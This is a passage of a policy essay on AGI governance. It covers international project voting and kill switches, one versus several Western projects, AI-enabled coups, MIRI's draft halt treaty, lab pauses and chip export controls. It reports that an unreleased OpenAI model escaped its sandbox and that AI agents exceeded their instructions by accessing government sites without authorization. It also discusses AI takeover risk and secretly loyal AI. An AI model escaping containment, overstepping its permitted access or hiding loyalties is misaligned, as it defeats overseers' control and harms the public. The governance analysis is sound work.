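The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI or when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States or any four founders could block one. The draft treaty at the end of the note keeps the two-thirds vote but omits the founders' separate consent. The United States could then, in principle, reach two thirds with countries that bought in later, even if every founding ally objected. The omission may be an oversight in a rough draft, but it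 would have serious consequences if the treaty were signed that way.

Timing is a bigger problem. Intelsat's partners could wait for a better deal because the United States gained no power in the meantime to act without their consent. The draft treaty would let the permanent arrangements wait until five years after somebody builds AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first. By then the allies might be negotiating with a country that had controlled superintelligence for years.

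The design includes technical safeguards against this. Leaders of all founding countries would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two thirds of the group. These safeguards would spread the power to stop AI more widely than the power to build it, but they would also have to work against the US government, which would be the most able to seize the data centres.

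### One Western project or several

In an earlier Forethought note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated in March 2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a more sceptical conclusion about centralizing, by which they mean merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. They use "Western" to mean mostly American. They compare how having one Western project or several would affect racing, the concentration of power and information security, which mainly concerns whether someone can steal the weights.

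A merger would end the race between American companies, but Davidson and Hadshar expect the gain to be smaller than it first appears. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety by giving companies reasons to examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell products that customers trust.

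A joint American project could either lengthen or shorten the country's lead over China. Pooling all the chips might speed up the work, and a longer lead would give the country more time to pause if its AI became dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and a shortage of new ideas might also cancel the gain from the pooled chips. And a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to pause just before reaching AGI, even with a comfortable lead.

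It is also unclear whether a single project would improve security. It would have fewer systems to protect and more money and government help to protect them. It would also be a more attractive target, so rivals might attack it harder and earlier. A very large project might have more people and buildings to guard than several small ones combined. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive.

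They expect the concentration of power to be the one effect that clearly counts against centralizing, though they are unsure how strongly. A single project would control more resources than any one company does now, and no Western rival would have the expertise to notice and expose abuses. It would have less reason to sell its best AI to everyone else, so other people's capabilities would fall behind. It would also be closer to the government, and a single president can control one project more tightly than five.

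Good rules could reduce these dangers. For instance, the project might do only the basic training and safety tests, and let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Davidson and Hadshar still worry, because a monopoly may lose nothing by breaking its own rules. If it hoards its AI, customers have no competitor to switch to. They had seen no plan that would plausibly bind such a project once it was very powerful.

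Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that centralizing would do net harm. They more firmly reject certainty that it would help: "If you are very confident that centralizing would be good — you shouldn't be." They also think that how well a project is run matters more than whether there is one project or several, so a well-designed monopoly could be better than badly regulated competitors.

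Davidson and Hadshar list several ways they might be wrong. The most important may be their estimate of the danger from AI itself. They put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many in the safety camp do. A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a merger cuts the chance of an AI takeover by a quarter but doubles, from 10% to 20%, the chance that a small group seizes permanent power if humans stay in control. For someone who starts with an 8% chance of AI takeover, the merger raises the total risk from about 17% to 25%, but for someone who starts at 60%, it lowers the total from 64% to 56%. The total stays the same if the initial chance of AI takeover is one third.

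These calculations assume that a human dictatorship is no better than an AI takeover. Anyone who considers a dictatorship less terrible will accept a merger at a lower risk of takeover. But the result depends mostly on the first assumption, about how much a merger reduces that risk. If a merger doesn't reduce it at all, merging isn't worthwhile however high the risk is to begin with, and Davidson and Hadshar doubt that a merger would reduce the risk significantly. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about a merger because they have different expectations of China.

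### The critics' replies

Some critics think the note omits the simplest argument for fewer projects, which is that each extra developer adds risk even if nobody races, as in the five-developer model without containment. Davidson and Hadshar's comparison accounts for haste and theft, but not for the risk that a careful project fails through an honest mistake.

Another reply concerns security. The note compares one project with several at the same date, when the single project would probably be ahead because it had pooled everyone's chips. A critic pointed out that nearly all the risks depend much more on how capable the AI is than on the date, so a fair comparison would hold capability fixed. Several projects would reach a given level later, but spies would presumably want the weights just as badly then. On this view, much of the extra danger of attack comes from being ahead rather than from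 being the only project. Holding capability fixed also reveals a disadvantage of merging that the note understates, since a faster project has less time to secure itself before its AI becomes worth stealing.

Others replied that if five companies hold equally dangerous weights, a thief needs to succeed only at the least secure one, and that five companies employ more people who might leak secrets. This is a strong objection to Forethought's hope that the government can secure several companies, unless it enforces the same standard on all of them.

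Critics also disagreed about speed. One expected centralizing to slow progress massively and considered this the main reason to do it. They gave the example of nuclear fusion, saying that many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until one faction won most of the government funding for its preferred reactor design and progress became very slow. Someone else replied that fusion had been waiting for better magnets and materials, and that the field had probably centralized because the problem was hard. The example is too disputed to settle much, but it shows that the case for a merger can rest on opposite predictions, with some supporters hoping for a faster project and others for a slower one.

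One critic was weighing the benefits of an American project but gave up on the idea because they expected the current administration to appoint a leader who neither understood the dangers nor cared about them. That objection applies to one government at one time, but a bad appointment does more harm when there is only one project. Nick Bostrom had a similar fear about a bad singleton. If several companies are building AGI, a reckless chief executive controls only one of them. This helps only if the company can't destroy everyone by itself.

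Davidson and Hadshar also dispute that a merger is coming anyway. Rising costs push towards fewer projects, but two projects can split the revenue and both profit if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to build. A leader whose AI improves itself could pull away from its rivals. Regulators could limit its lead by requiring cheap public access to near-frontier models, or by making it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. Governments can also be deeply involved without merging projects. The order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 supports this last point, since the government didn't need to own the company or run a national project. Two years after the note, three American labs still compete at the frontier despite the rising cost.

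### Who would hold the power

Concentration of power, the fear behind Forethought's position, has become a research subject of its own. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three things that would make it easier for a small group to seize power with AI. One is an AI workforce loyal to the head of an institution. In the past, anyone who wanted to overthrow a government needed soldiers and officials, who could stop the attempt if enough of them refused to take part. AI systems that did the same jobs and obeyed only the person at the top would remove that check.

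Another is secret loyalty, which an insider might build into a system so that it appeared to serve the public while working for someone else. The third is exclusive access to AI especially useful for a coup, such as systems that plan strategy or break into computers. Forethought's 2024 note links the last two to centralization. A single project could more easily keep its best systems to itself, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to find a hidden loyalty.

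Davidson and colleagues propose rules on the legitimate use of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and spreading power among several parties so that others could resist a coup. The last is close to what the participatory camp asks for. But power may also concentrate without a coup. In an interview that Qureshi summarised, Hadshar described how people might lose their economic importance as AI did their work, and how disruption to public knowledge might keep them from noticing what was happening. Both changes would make a later seizure of power easier, and better rules inside a single AI project would do little to prevent them.

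*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published under a pseudonym in Forethought's newsletter in November, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves alignment, so that AI reliably does what the people in charge of it intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see the danger coming and has the means to stop it.

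These figures are very unreliable. The author combined gut estimates with a simple model, but the model's inputs were more detailed gut estimates, so it can make the guesses consistent without adding evidence. The ranges are wide, and there are no past cases of superintelligence to check them against. The 23% also applies only if both assumptions hold. Someone who gives that even odds would reduce it to about 12%, then add the probability of the same outcome in scenarios where either assumption fails.

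The figures also don't compare one project with several. The 8% is as low as it is because a separate government is watching the companies, so it doesn't show that AGI is safer with companies than with governments. A national project would remove that separation, and could turn an alliance between an elected leader and an AI company into official policy. However, the danger of an autocracy overtaking the democracies is a common reason for wanting a national project. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the percentages because it draws attention to heads of government, whom people worried about AI companies can easily overlook.

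Even the ranking is open to dispute. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power. Armies, police and auditors will increasingly need AI to defend against other people's AI, and eventually every military might depend on it completely. A government might then see a company becoming too powerful but have no independent means to stop it, which would undercut the reason for the low estimate. The top companies are within months of one another for now, as Cotra notes, so a government can turn to a competitor. It couldn't do that if one company pulled far ahead or if the government had merged them all.

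An international project doesn't necessarily solve this. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* observes that a government can take control of a company that becomes too powerful, but nobody has the same power over a government's own AGI project. Other countries might restrain it by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment. A large coalition would be harder to threaten, because it could include the whole chip supply chain and leave fewer adversaries outside. The size and lead that make an international project attractive therefore also weaken outside checks, and its voting rules and kill switches have to compensate. Forethought's two notes on joint projects reach different conclusions partly because the 2024 note gives more weight to competitors as a check, while the 2026 note gives more weight to founding governments that can check one another.

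These opponents of centralization belong to the safety camp by any ordinary description. They think that AI could take over and want stronger regulation, and MacAskill helped to found effective altruism. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation from the same movement, ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, although it puts AI takeover first. It warns that almost everyone could lose any say in the decisions that shape their lives, a concern close to Tang's. The safety camp's published work therefore does consider the dangers of a single controller, contrary to what a critic might claim.

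The agreement has limits. Forethought's preferred future might still contain only a few very large companies under close government supervision. Going from one developer to three doesn't give the public a say in what the AI should value. Forethought's researchers mainly want powerful institutions to restrain one another, while the participatory camp also wants ordinary people to help run the technology directly.

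Some in the safety camp have a different objection. One reader of 80,000 Hours' work on power concentration complained that it had left out the best remedy, a ban on superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. While such a ban held, nobody would have a superintelligence to rule with, and there would be no need to choose between one project and several.

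## Pauses: a draft treaty and companies acting alone

A ban on superintelligence would need to be enforced, possibly for decades. In MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China do this. The coalition would stop AI from becoming more capable, while people could keep using existing models.

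### What the treaty would forbid

The draft treaty would bar anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, the same limit that Hausenloy and colleagues chose for everyone outside MAGIC. Two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, used roughly four and five times that much. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit, by 2025. The first was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

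A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Without this limit, a company could keep improving an old model instead of training a new one.

Under the draft treaty, training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission. The developer would report its code, its data and the expected amount of computation to a new Coalition Technical Body, which could watch the run and pause it. Inspectors from the United States and from China would both have to approve. If Brazil joined, a Brazilian company would need both approvals to train a translation model of this size. Training below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission.

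Any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to move to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might have that many. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, sixteen of them would reach 10^22 FLOP in two weeks and 10^24 in four years. Someone with a cluster of that size could evade the approval rule quite easily, but would struggle to break the outright ban without linking many small clusters together.

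The agreement would restrict research on distributed or decentralized training, which links separate computers to train a model. It would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips and on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars could continue. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they expect that better algorithms would otherwise undo the limits on computing. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work. Governments would check on these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

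The participatory camp has a particular reason to object to the agreement, which would restrict research on decentralized training. This kind of training lets people without a large data centre pool their machines and build AI together. The agreement presumably restricts the research because scattered machines are hard to inspect. The main ban would have little direct effect on the camp's members, since few of them were going to train a frontier model.

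### Two governments with a veto

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and might never have more. Scher and colleagues defend the small membership by arguing that these countries lead in AI and that an agreement is easier to adjust if few parties have to consent. The council would decide by consensus. It would set policies and budgets, approve surprise inspections and appoint the head of the technical body. Either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

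Other countries would have less power. They could request inspections, help staff the division that decides which research to restrict, and attend a review conference every three years, but they couldn't amend the agreement without the council. The technical body would test new models in secret, and its head would release the details only if that seemed necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

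Members could punish violators with sanctions and visa bans. In an emergency, or as a last resort, they could use cyber or military attacks against facilities developing superintelligence, including those in countries that had never signed. The council would review whether an attack had been necessary and proportionate, but it has only two members and acts by consensus, so it is unlikely to condemn an American or Chinese attack. A country could leave with twelve months' notice. During that time it would have to cooperate with steps to prevent it from pursuing superintelligence afterwards, so a small country would probably leave with no more freedom to build AI than it had as a member.

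So this halt would concentrate only some kinds of power. Nobody would build superintelligence, and people would keep their access to existing models, but the power to decide and to stop others would go mostly to two governments. Because they are rivals and each could block the other, this arrangement is safer than one government in sole charge. However, their vetoes would mainly protect them from each other and do much less for everyone else.

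### The authoritarian risk

Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", since somebody could abuse the central sites for chips, the monitoring of training or the tracking of researchers. But they argue that the present course is far riskier. On that course, they say, a private company will probably build superintelligence, perhaps with help from government agencies and with little public oversight. If the system does what its makers want, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in the world. A halt would keep the technology from all of them while the world worked out how to govern it. Scher and colleagues also suggest safeguards, including narrow legal powers and shared control between countries.

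Their comparison favours the halt if the alternative is ten people controlling a superintelligence, though the figure of one to ten people is only a guess. A government that can inspect data centres has far less power than one with a superhuman AI that obeys it. But few opponents of centralization want that alternative. Forethought's researchers want several companies under strong regulation, so comparing the treaty with that would be fairer.

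Another alternative is to build defences against dangerous AI and spread them widely. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because some attacks, perhaps biological ones, may always be cheaper than the defence against them, and attackers might get the necessary AI first even where defenders would eventually win.

MIRI hopes to police research by non-invasive means, but Carlsmith thinks governments would need a surveillance system that would be "extremely scary in itself", much scarier than controls on chips, to be highly confident that nobody was doing secret AI research. If he is right, the agreement would need either more surveillance than its drafters want or more tolerance for cheating.

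He suggests ways to limit abuse, such as dividing oversight among several independent bodies and setting an expiry date for their powers. MIRI's agreement includes regular reviews, but Scher and colleagues intend it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Either superpower could block any amendment to relax it.

A halt could also make power less concentrated than it would otherwise become. Carlsmith points out that it would give countries time to adapt their checks and balances to AI and could stop any one of them from using AI to seize military supremacy. Even a government that dismissed the danger of losing control of AI might sign for that reason. He doesn't estimate the net effect, and he warns people who care mainly about alignment not to assume that restraint also makes power less concentrated.

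### A stag hunt between two countries

A treaty depends on the United States and China both wanting one. Carlsmith disputes the common view that they can't because AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other side does. In his example of two countries, a country that builds superintelligence first expects a 50% chance of extinction and otherwise a world order that it leads. If its rival gets there first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and otherwise the resulting order is somewhere between the two.

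In an invented example, the country scores a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 50, a shared one at 75 and extinction at 0. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth 20, which is 40% of 50. Rushing too is worth 35 if each side has an even chance of finishing first, so the country should rush. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 50 and holding back is worth 67.5, so the country should also hold back.

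Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each will wait for the stag if he trusts the others to wait, and chase a hare if he doesn't, so both patterns are stable. Carlsmith argues that predictions about the other side can be self-fulfilling. If American officials keep announcing that China would never slow down, they give China a reason not to slow down.

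With the same numbers, the hope could fail if the country scores a world under its rival below about 11 and a shared world halfway between that score and 100. Rushing then beats holding back even if the rival waits, which turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments could both believe that superintelligence might kill everyone and still race, because each dreads living under the other. The fear of concentrated power therefore works against a joint halt as well as a joint project.

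Carlsmith adds a case worse than either game, in which a government doesn't believe in the danger. That government will rush no matter what its rival does, and it won't want an agreement.

### How a halt would end

A halt must eventually end unless people give up superintelligence for good, which Carlsmith thinks would be a serious mistake. He would rather have a system that lets developers take each new step only after they show evidence of safety. This is harder for rivals than simply stopping, because they have no reviewer that both would trust. The United States would also have to assume that any methods it disclosed would leak to a hidden Chinese project.

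The rivals could share everything, but the leader would lose its advantage, and there would be less reason to keep the projects separate. They could approve nothing, but then the halt could not end. AI-assisted checks might someday let a reviewer confirm that a system is safe without learning how it works, but Carlsmith mentions this only as a possibility. One dominant country could also restrain its rivals without letting them review its own work. That would solve the problem of leaks but concentrate power more than any of the other options.

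MIRI's agreement mostly avoids the problem while it is in force, because it would allow training only with methods that inspectors already know. The problem would return when the restrictions were lifted. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting them, including a scientific consensus that alignment methods work, a research field with years of success, and strong controls on misuse. Another is the creation of a globally monitored AI development project. If that were the only project allowed, the halt would end in something like MAGIC, and all the arguments about a single developer would apply again.

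A separate dispute concerns how long a halt should last. Carlsmith compares the gains in safety with two costs of waiting. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and safe superintelligence might save many of them. He also assumes a 0.1% chance per year of an existential catastrophe from other causes, which superintelligence might prevent. Another year of delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight the survival of civilization is given relative to the lives of people now alive. He thinks research could keep achieving that for years, though maybe not for decades. Bostrom, in work that Carlsmith discusses, considered only people now alive and favoured a halt of at most a few years.

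Carlsmith's calculation leaves out the danger from the halt itself. Suppose each year of the halt carried a 0.5% chance of somebody turning the inspection system into a permanent tyranny, and that this would be as bad as extinction. Someone who cares about the survival of civilization would then need each year of delay to reduce the risk from AI by 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.1. That might be easy in the first few years, when researchers are making the simplest discoveries, and hard in the twentieth. A short halt is therefore much easier to defend against the charge of concentrating power than one that might last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that could last longer in case five years isn't enough.

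Their conditions do not include public support. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence requires both public support and scientific agreement. On paper, that gives ordinary people the veto that MIRI gives to two governments, which is closer to what Tang wants. Tang signed the 2023 extinction statement, but that does not commit her to this one, because the earlier text did not call for a ban. The Statement on Superintelligence is very short and does not specify who would measure public support or in which countries. A government could claim public support even if its citizens could not safely disagree.

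There is a little evidence that people who distrust central control would accept a delay. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin ran nine small polls in which people chose between delaying advanced AI for everyone and letting a single group monopolize it, and a majority preferred the delay in all nine. The respondents were not a random sample, and people who answer polls by a founder of Ethereum probably dislike monopolies more than most. The polls also didn't offer many competing developers as an option, and it is easier to favour a delay in the abstract than one with inspectors and a council of two governments. Still, the answers suggest that some of the opposition to safety proposals is more about who would be left in control than about slowing down.

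### OpenAI and Anthropic slow down

A company can slow down without a treaty. Carlsmith calls this individual restraint, as opposed to collective restraint, which involves several parties. A leading company can spend its lead on safety work, or a company can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. Neither requires power over anyone else, so he worries much less about centralization here. But the other companies carry on, and if the most careful one drops out, the frontier becomes slightly more concentrated and is left to less careful companies.

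Acting alone, OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In August it paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company kept it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September it paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorization. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). By the company's own account, that pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

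OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI set that standard, judged the model against it, and decided when its own training was safe to resume. The pauses show that a company will stop valuable work after a safety scare, at least for a week or two, but they left the power to stop AI with the company.

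In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something more systematic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that companies should improve their models more slowly, with outside evaluators confirming that they were taking enough time over safety. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, and thought the time would also help the public deliberate. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

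*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage of the November essay in which Amodei announced a delay. Anthropic had put off the first main stage of training its next model, called pretraining, by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He called the delay very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei recommended a law requiring all companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

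Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will probably make very little difference to when dangerous AI arrives, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect with a model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

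The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. Lifland expects that if Anthropic waited 14 days each time, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence and got 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day one. During each wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

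Neither estimate comes near a year. Their agreement is weak evidence, because both rely on the same model of a process nobody has yet seen completed. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of about ten for Anthropic's 14-day wait to gain the year Amodei hopes for, and by a factor of about three for a 60-day law to do so.

People in the safety camp thought the measures far too weak. Häggström had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85, and he wants the car to stop. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research soon, partly to show China that it is serious,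 and then to negotiate. If China were determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as its lead allowed.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would now use its chips for the later stages. Another defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone, arguing that a company would lower the odds of a good outcome by stopping if it thinks things will go well 80% of the time when it builds powerful AI first and only 60% of the time when a rival does. The arithmetic is right, and the argument closely resembles Carlsmith's case of a rival who rushes. But every company can believe that it is the safest, and at most one of them is correct.

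Participatory critics are more likely to object that Amodei is the wrong person to decide. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but argues that nobody can rely on the industry to restrain itself. He notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. When Amodei compares outside evaluators at AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, Karpf replies that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without that backing can warn the public but can't make a company stop.

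### Slowing down together

Many people inside the companies also think acting alone isn't enough. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down. By September, at a meeting with OpenAI's staff, Sam Altman was discussing a voluntary pause alongside rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Amodei published his first essay on 12 September, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it that day.

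Less than a week later, on 18 September, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that the agreement will reduce the value of their subscriptions. The plaintiffs say most of the coordination dates to 12 September but began with the employees' statement in July (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

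The plaintiffs distinguish between individual and collective restraint much as Carlsmith does. They accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety, but they complain that the companies tried to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). If the court agrees with them, companies would be allowed to restrain themselves only individually, which does the least to address a race, unless the government steps in.

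The court will have to decide whether four executives who endorse the same essay have made an agreement. The employees' statement looks like weak evidence of one, since it asked a government to act and committed no company to anything. The suit does raise a worry the participatory camp would recognise, that a few competitors who agree on how fast AI should improve are deciding for everyone else, even if they choose the right speed. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, went further and argued that leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies could get everybody killed.

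Amodei had anticipated the legal problem in the September essay, where he wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the government to mediate talks between the labs or at least allow them. Most of the antitrust specialists who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a special exemption but said they would welcome guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

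A law that made every company slow down would avoid this difficulty, because companies that obey a statute haven't made a deal with one another. In his second essay, Amodei proposes letting the government block a dangerous model's training, internal use or release through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power. He expects many disputed judgments, but he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

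This is close to how aviation works. A federal regulator wouldn't have to be the only check. Amodei wants American states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to stay liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they followed federal rules. Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees with both in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A federal agency, a state legislature and a jury could then each restrain an American company without building AI themselves. None of them could restrain a company in China, so the United States would still be looking for a treaty with China or another way to slow Chinese developers.

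## Control through chips

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling the specialised chips it uses. The United States can already slow Chinese developers this way without a treaty, because most chips used to train advanced AI are American designs and the government can decide who may buy them. Supporters of a halt would use compute governance to detect cheating, while governments that want to win the race use it against their rivals. Vitalik Buterin, who distrusts concentrated power, has proposed a version that he hopes would favour nobody.

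### Why chips are easier to govern than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard statement of the idea. Its nineteen contributors included Yoshua Bengio and several people at OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They start by observing that AI needs data, algorithms and compute (computing power). Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and power.

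Large amounts of compute are detectable, since a frontier model needs thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. Compute is also excludable, since a seller can refuse to supply chips, and quantifiable, so a law can set a limit in chips or in FLOP. The supply depends on very few firms. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

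These properties make it much easier to control who builds AI than who uses it, because a single copy of a finished model can run on relatively few chips.

A government could use its control over compute to spread AI development more widely, by giving universities and small firms chips they couldn't otherwise afford. Sastry and colleagues list this among their policy options. But most of the instruments governments have adopted or are considering restrict access.

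### What is law in late 2026

Reporting thresholds are law in the European Union, as are export controls in the United States. A bill in Congress would introduce checks on where chips are located. Limits built into chips exist only as designs.

Reporting is the least intrusive of these. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 also required reports, including on computing clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second, about the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

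A reporting rule gives a regulator information and some influence over how developers work, but it doesn't let anyone switch a system off. It also depends on developers reporting honestly. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check the figures companies report. A developer can also stay under the reporting threshold by training a small model on a larger one's outputs, or by having a finished model do more computation for each answer.

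The United States has used export controls to restrict sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the controls to Chinese companies that rent such chips in other countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that exporters also need licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, so an exporter might not need a licence to supply an American company's data centre in Brazil but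 would need one to supply a Brazilian university.

One government holds this power, mostly through its executive branch. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, put the rule into force without first asking for public comment, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The executive can loosen the controls just as quickly. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. President Trump had announced that he would allow such sales in exchange for 25% of the revenue, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Selling exceptions to a restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe is alarming. The sales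 make more sense if the restriction is meant to secure a commercial or strategic advantage, but then it is a weak model for AI safety.

Smugglers also get around the controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If all of those chips were equivalent to H100s and belonged to one company, that company would have about a quarter of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The estimate is very uncertain because researchers infer the total from the smuggling that investigators caught.

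### Checking where chips are and switching them off

Smuggling is the main reason for interest in location checks. In the most promising method, a trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

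Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five ways to check where chips are, including video inspections and inventory software. They found that only physical inspections and timed signals were secure and accurate enough. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, timed signals always detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did.

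The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect diverted chips. The industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November 2026 Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence act. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) points out that the committee version would allow "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler could prepare for if the schedule were known. The Commerce Department would choose among the permitted methods.

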